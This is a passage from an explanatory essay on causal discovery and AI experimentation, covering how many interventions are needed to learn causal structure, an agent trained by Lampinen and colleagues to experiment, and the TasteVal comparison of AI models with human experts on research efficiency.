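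Practical limits also raise the number of experiments needed. Randomising the activity of half a cell's genes would probably kill it. If an experiment could randomise at most 100 of 20,000 genes, their formula gives 864 experiments instead of 15. A superintelligence that had read all of biology would have a lot of prior knowledge, which could reduce that number.

Experimenters often can't choose their interventions so carefully. *Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) studies interventions on single variables picked at random. It allows hidden common causes but assumes that each intervention noticeably changes everything it affects, directly or indirectly. In dense random diagrams, the expected share of arrows that the method gets backwards approaches zero as the number of variables grows. This guarantee doesn't extend to sparse diagrams, which are probably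 more realistic.

### Learning to experiment well

In 2023, Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a system can learn to experiment from records alone. They trained an agent to imitate an expert who set each of five variables in turn and then used the results to pursue a goal. The causal diagram changed every time, but in the training records one variable, D, never affected another, E. In the test, D was the main influence on E. The agent discovered this by experimenting and then came close to the best possible score when told to make E as large as possible.

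In another test with ten variables, the agent received a cue showing which five mattered. It learned to experiment on only those five, even when it had never seen that combination before. But it had to intervene during the test, because watching the variables was not enough. Lampinen and colleagues caution that their causal diagrams were small, and that systems that learn by acting usually do better than those that learn only from records.

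AI systems can already choose some experiments more efficiently than experts. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts open-ended problems in AI research. Each model or expert designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments. Every attempt had up to 40 hours on one graphics processor.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each problem, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. At that rate, it would need about 17 hours of computing to match what the expert achieved in 40. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, which are not adjusted for how much computing they used, have doubled only about every 15 months and show no acceleration.

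Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems that give quick feedback and are easy to check. A model can try an idea, see that it failed and try another on the same day. An equally skilled researcher running a cancer trial that measures five-year survival would wait five years to learn whether the first idea worked.
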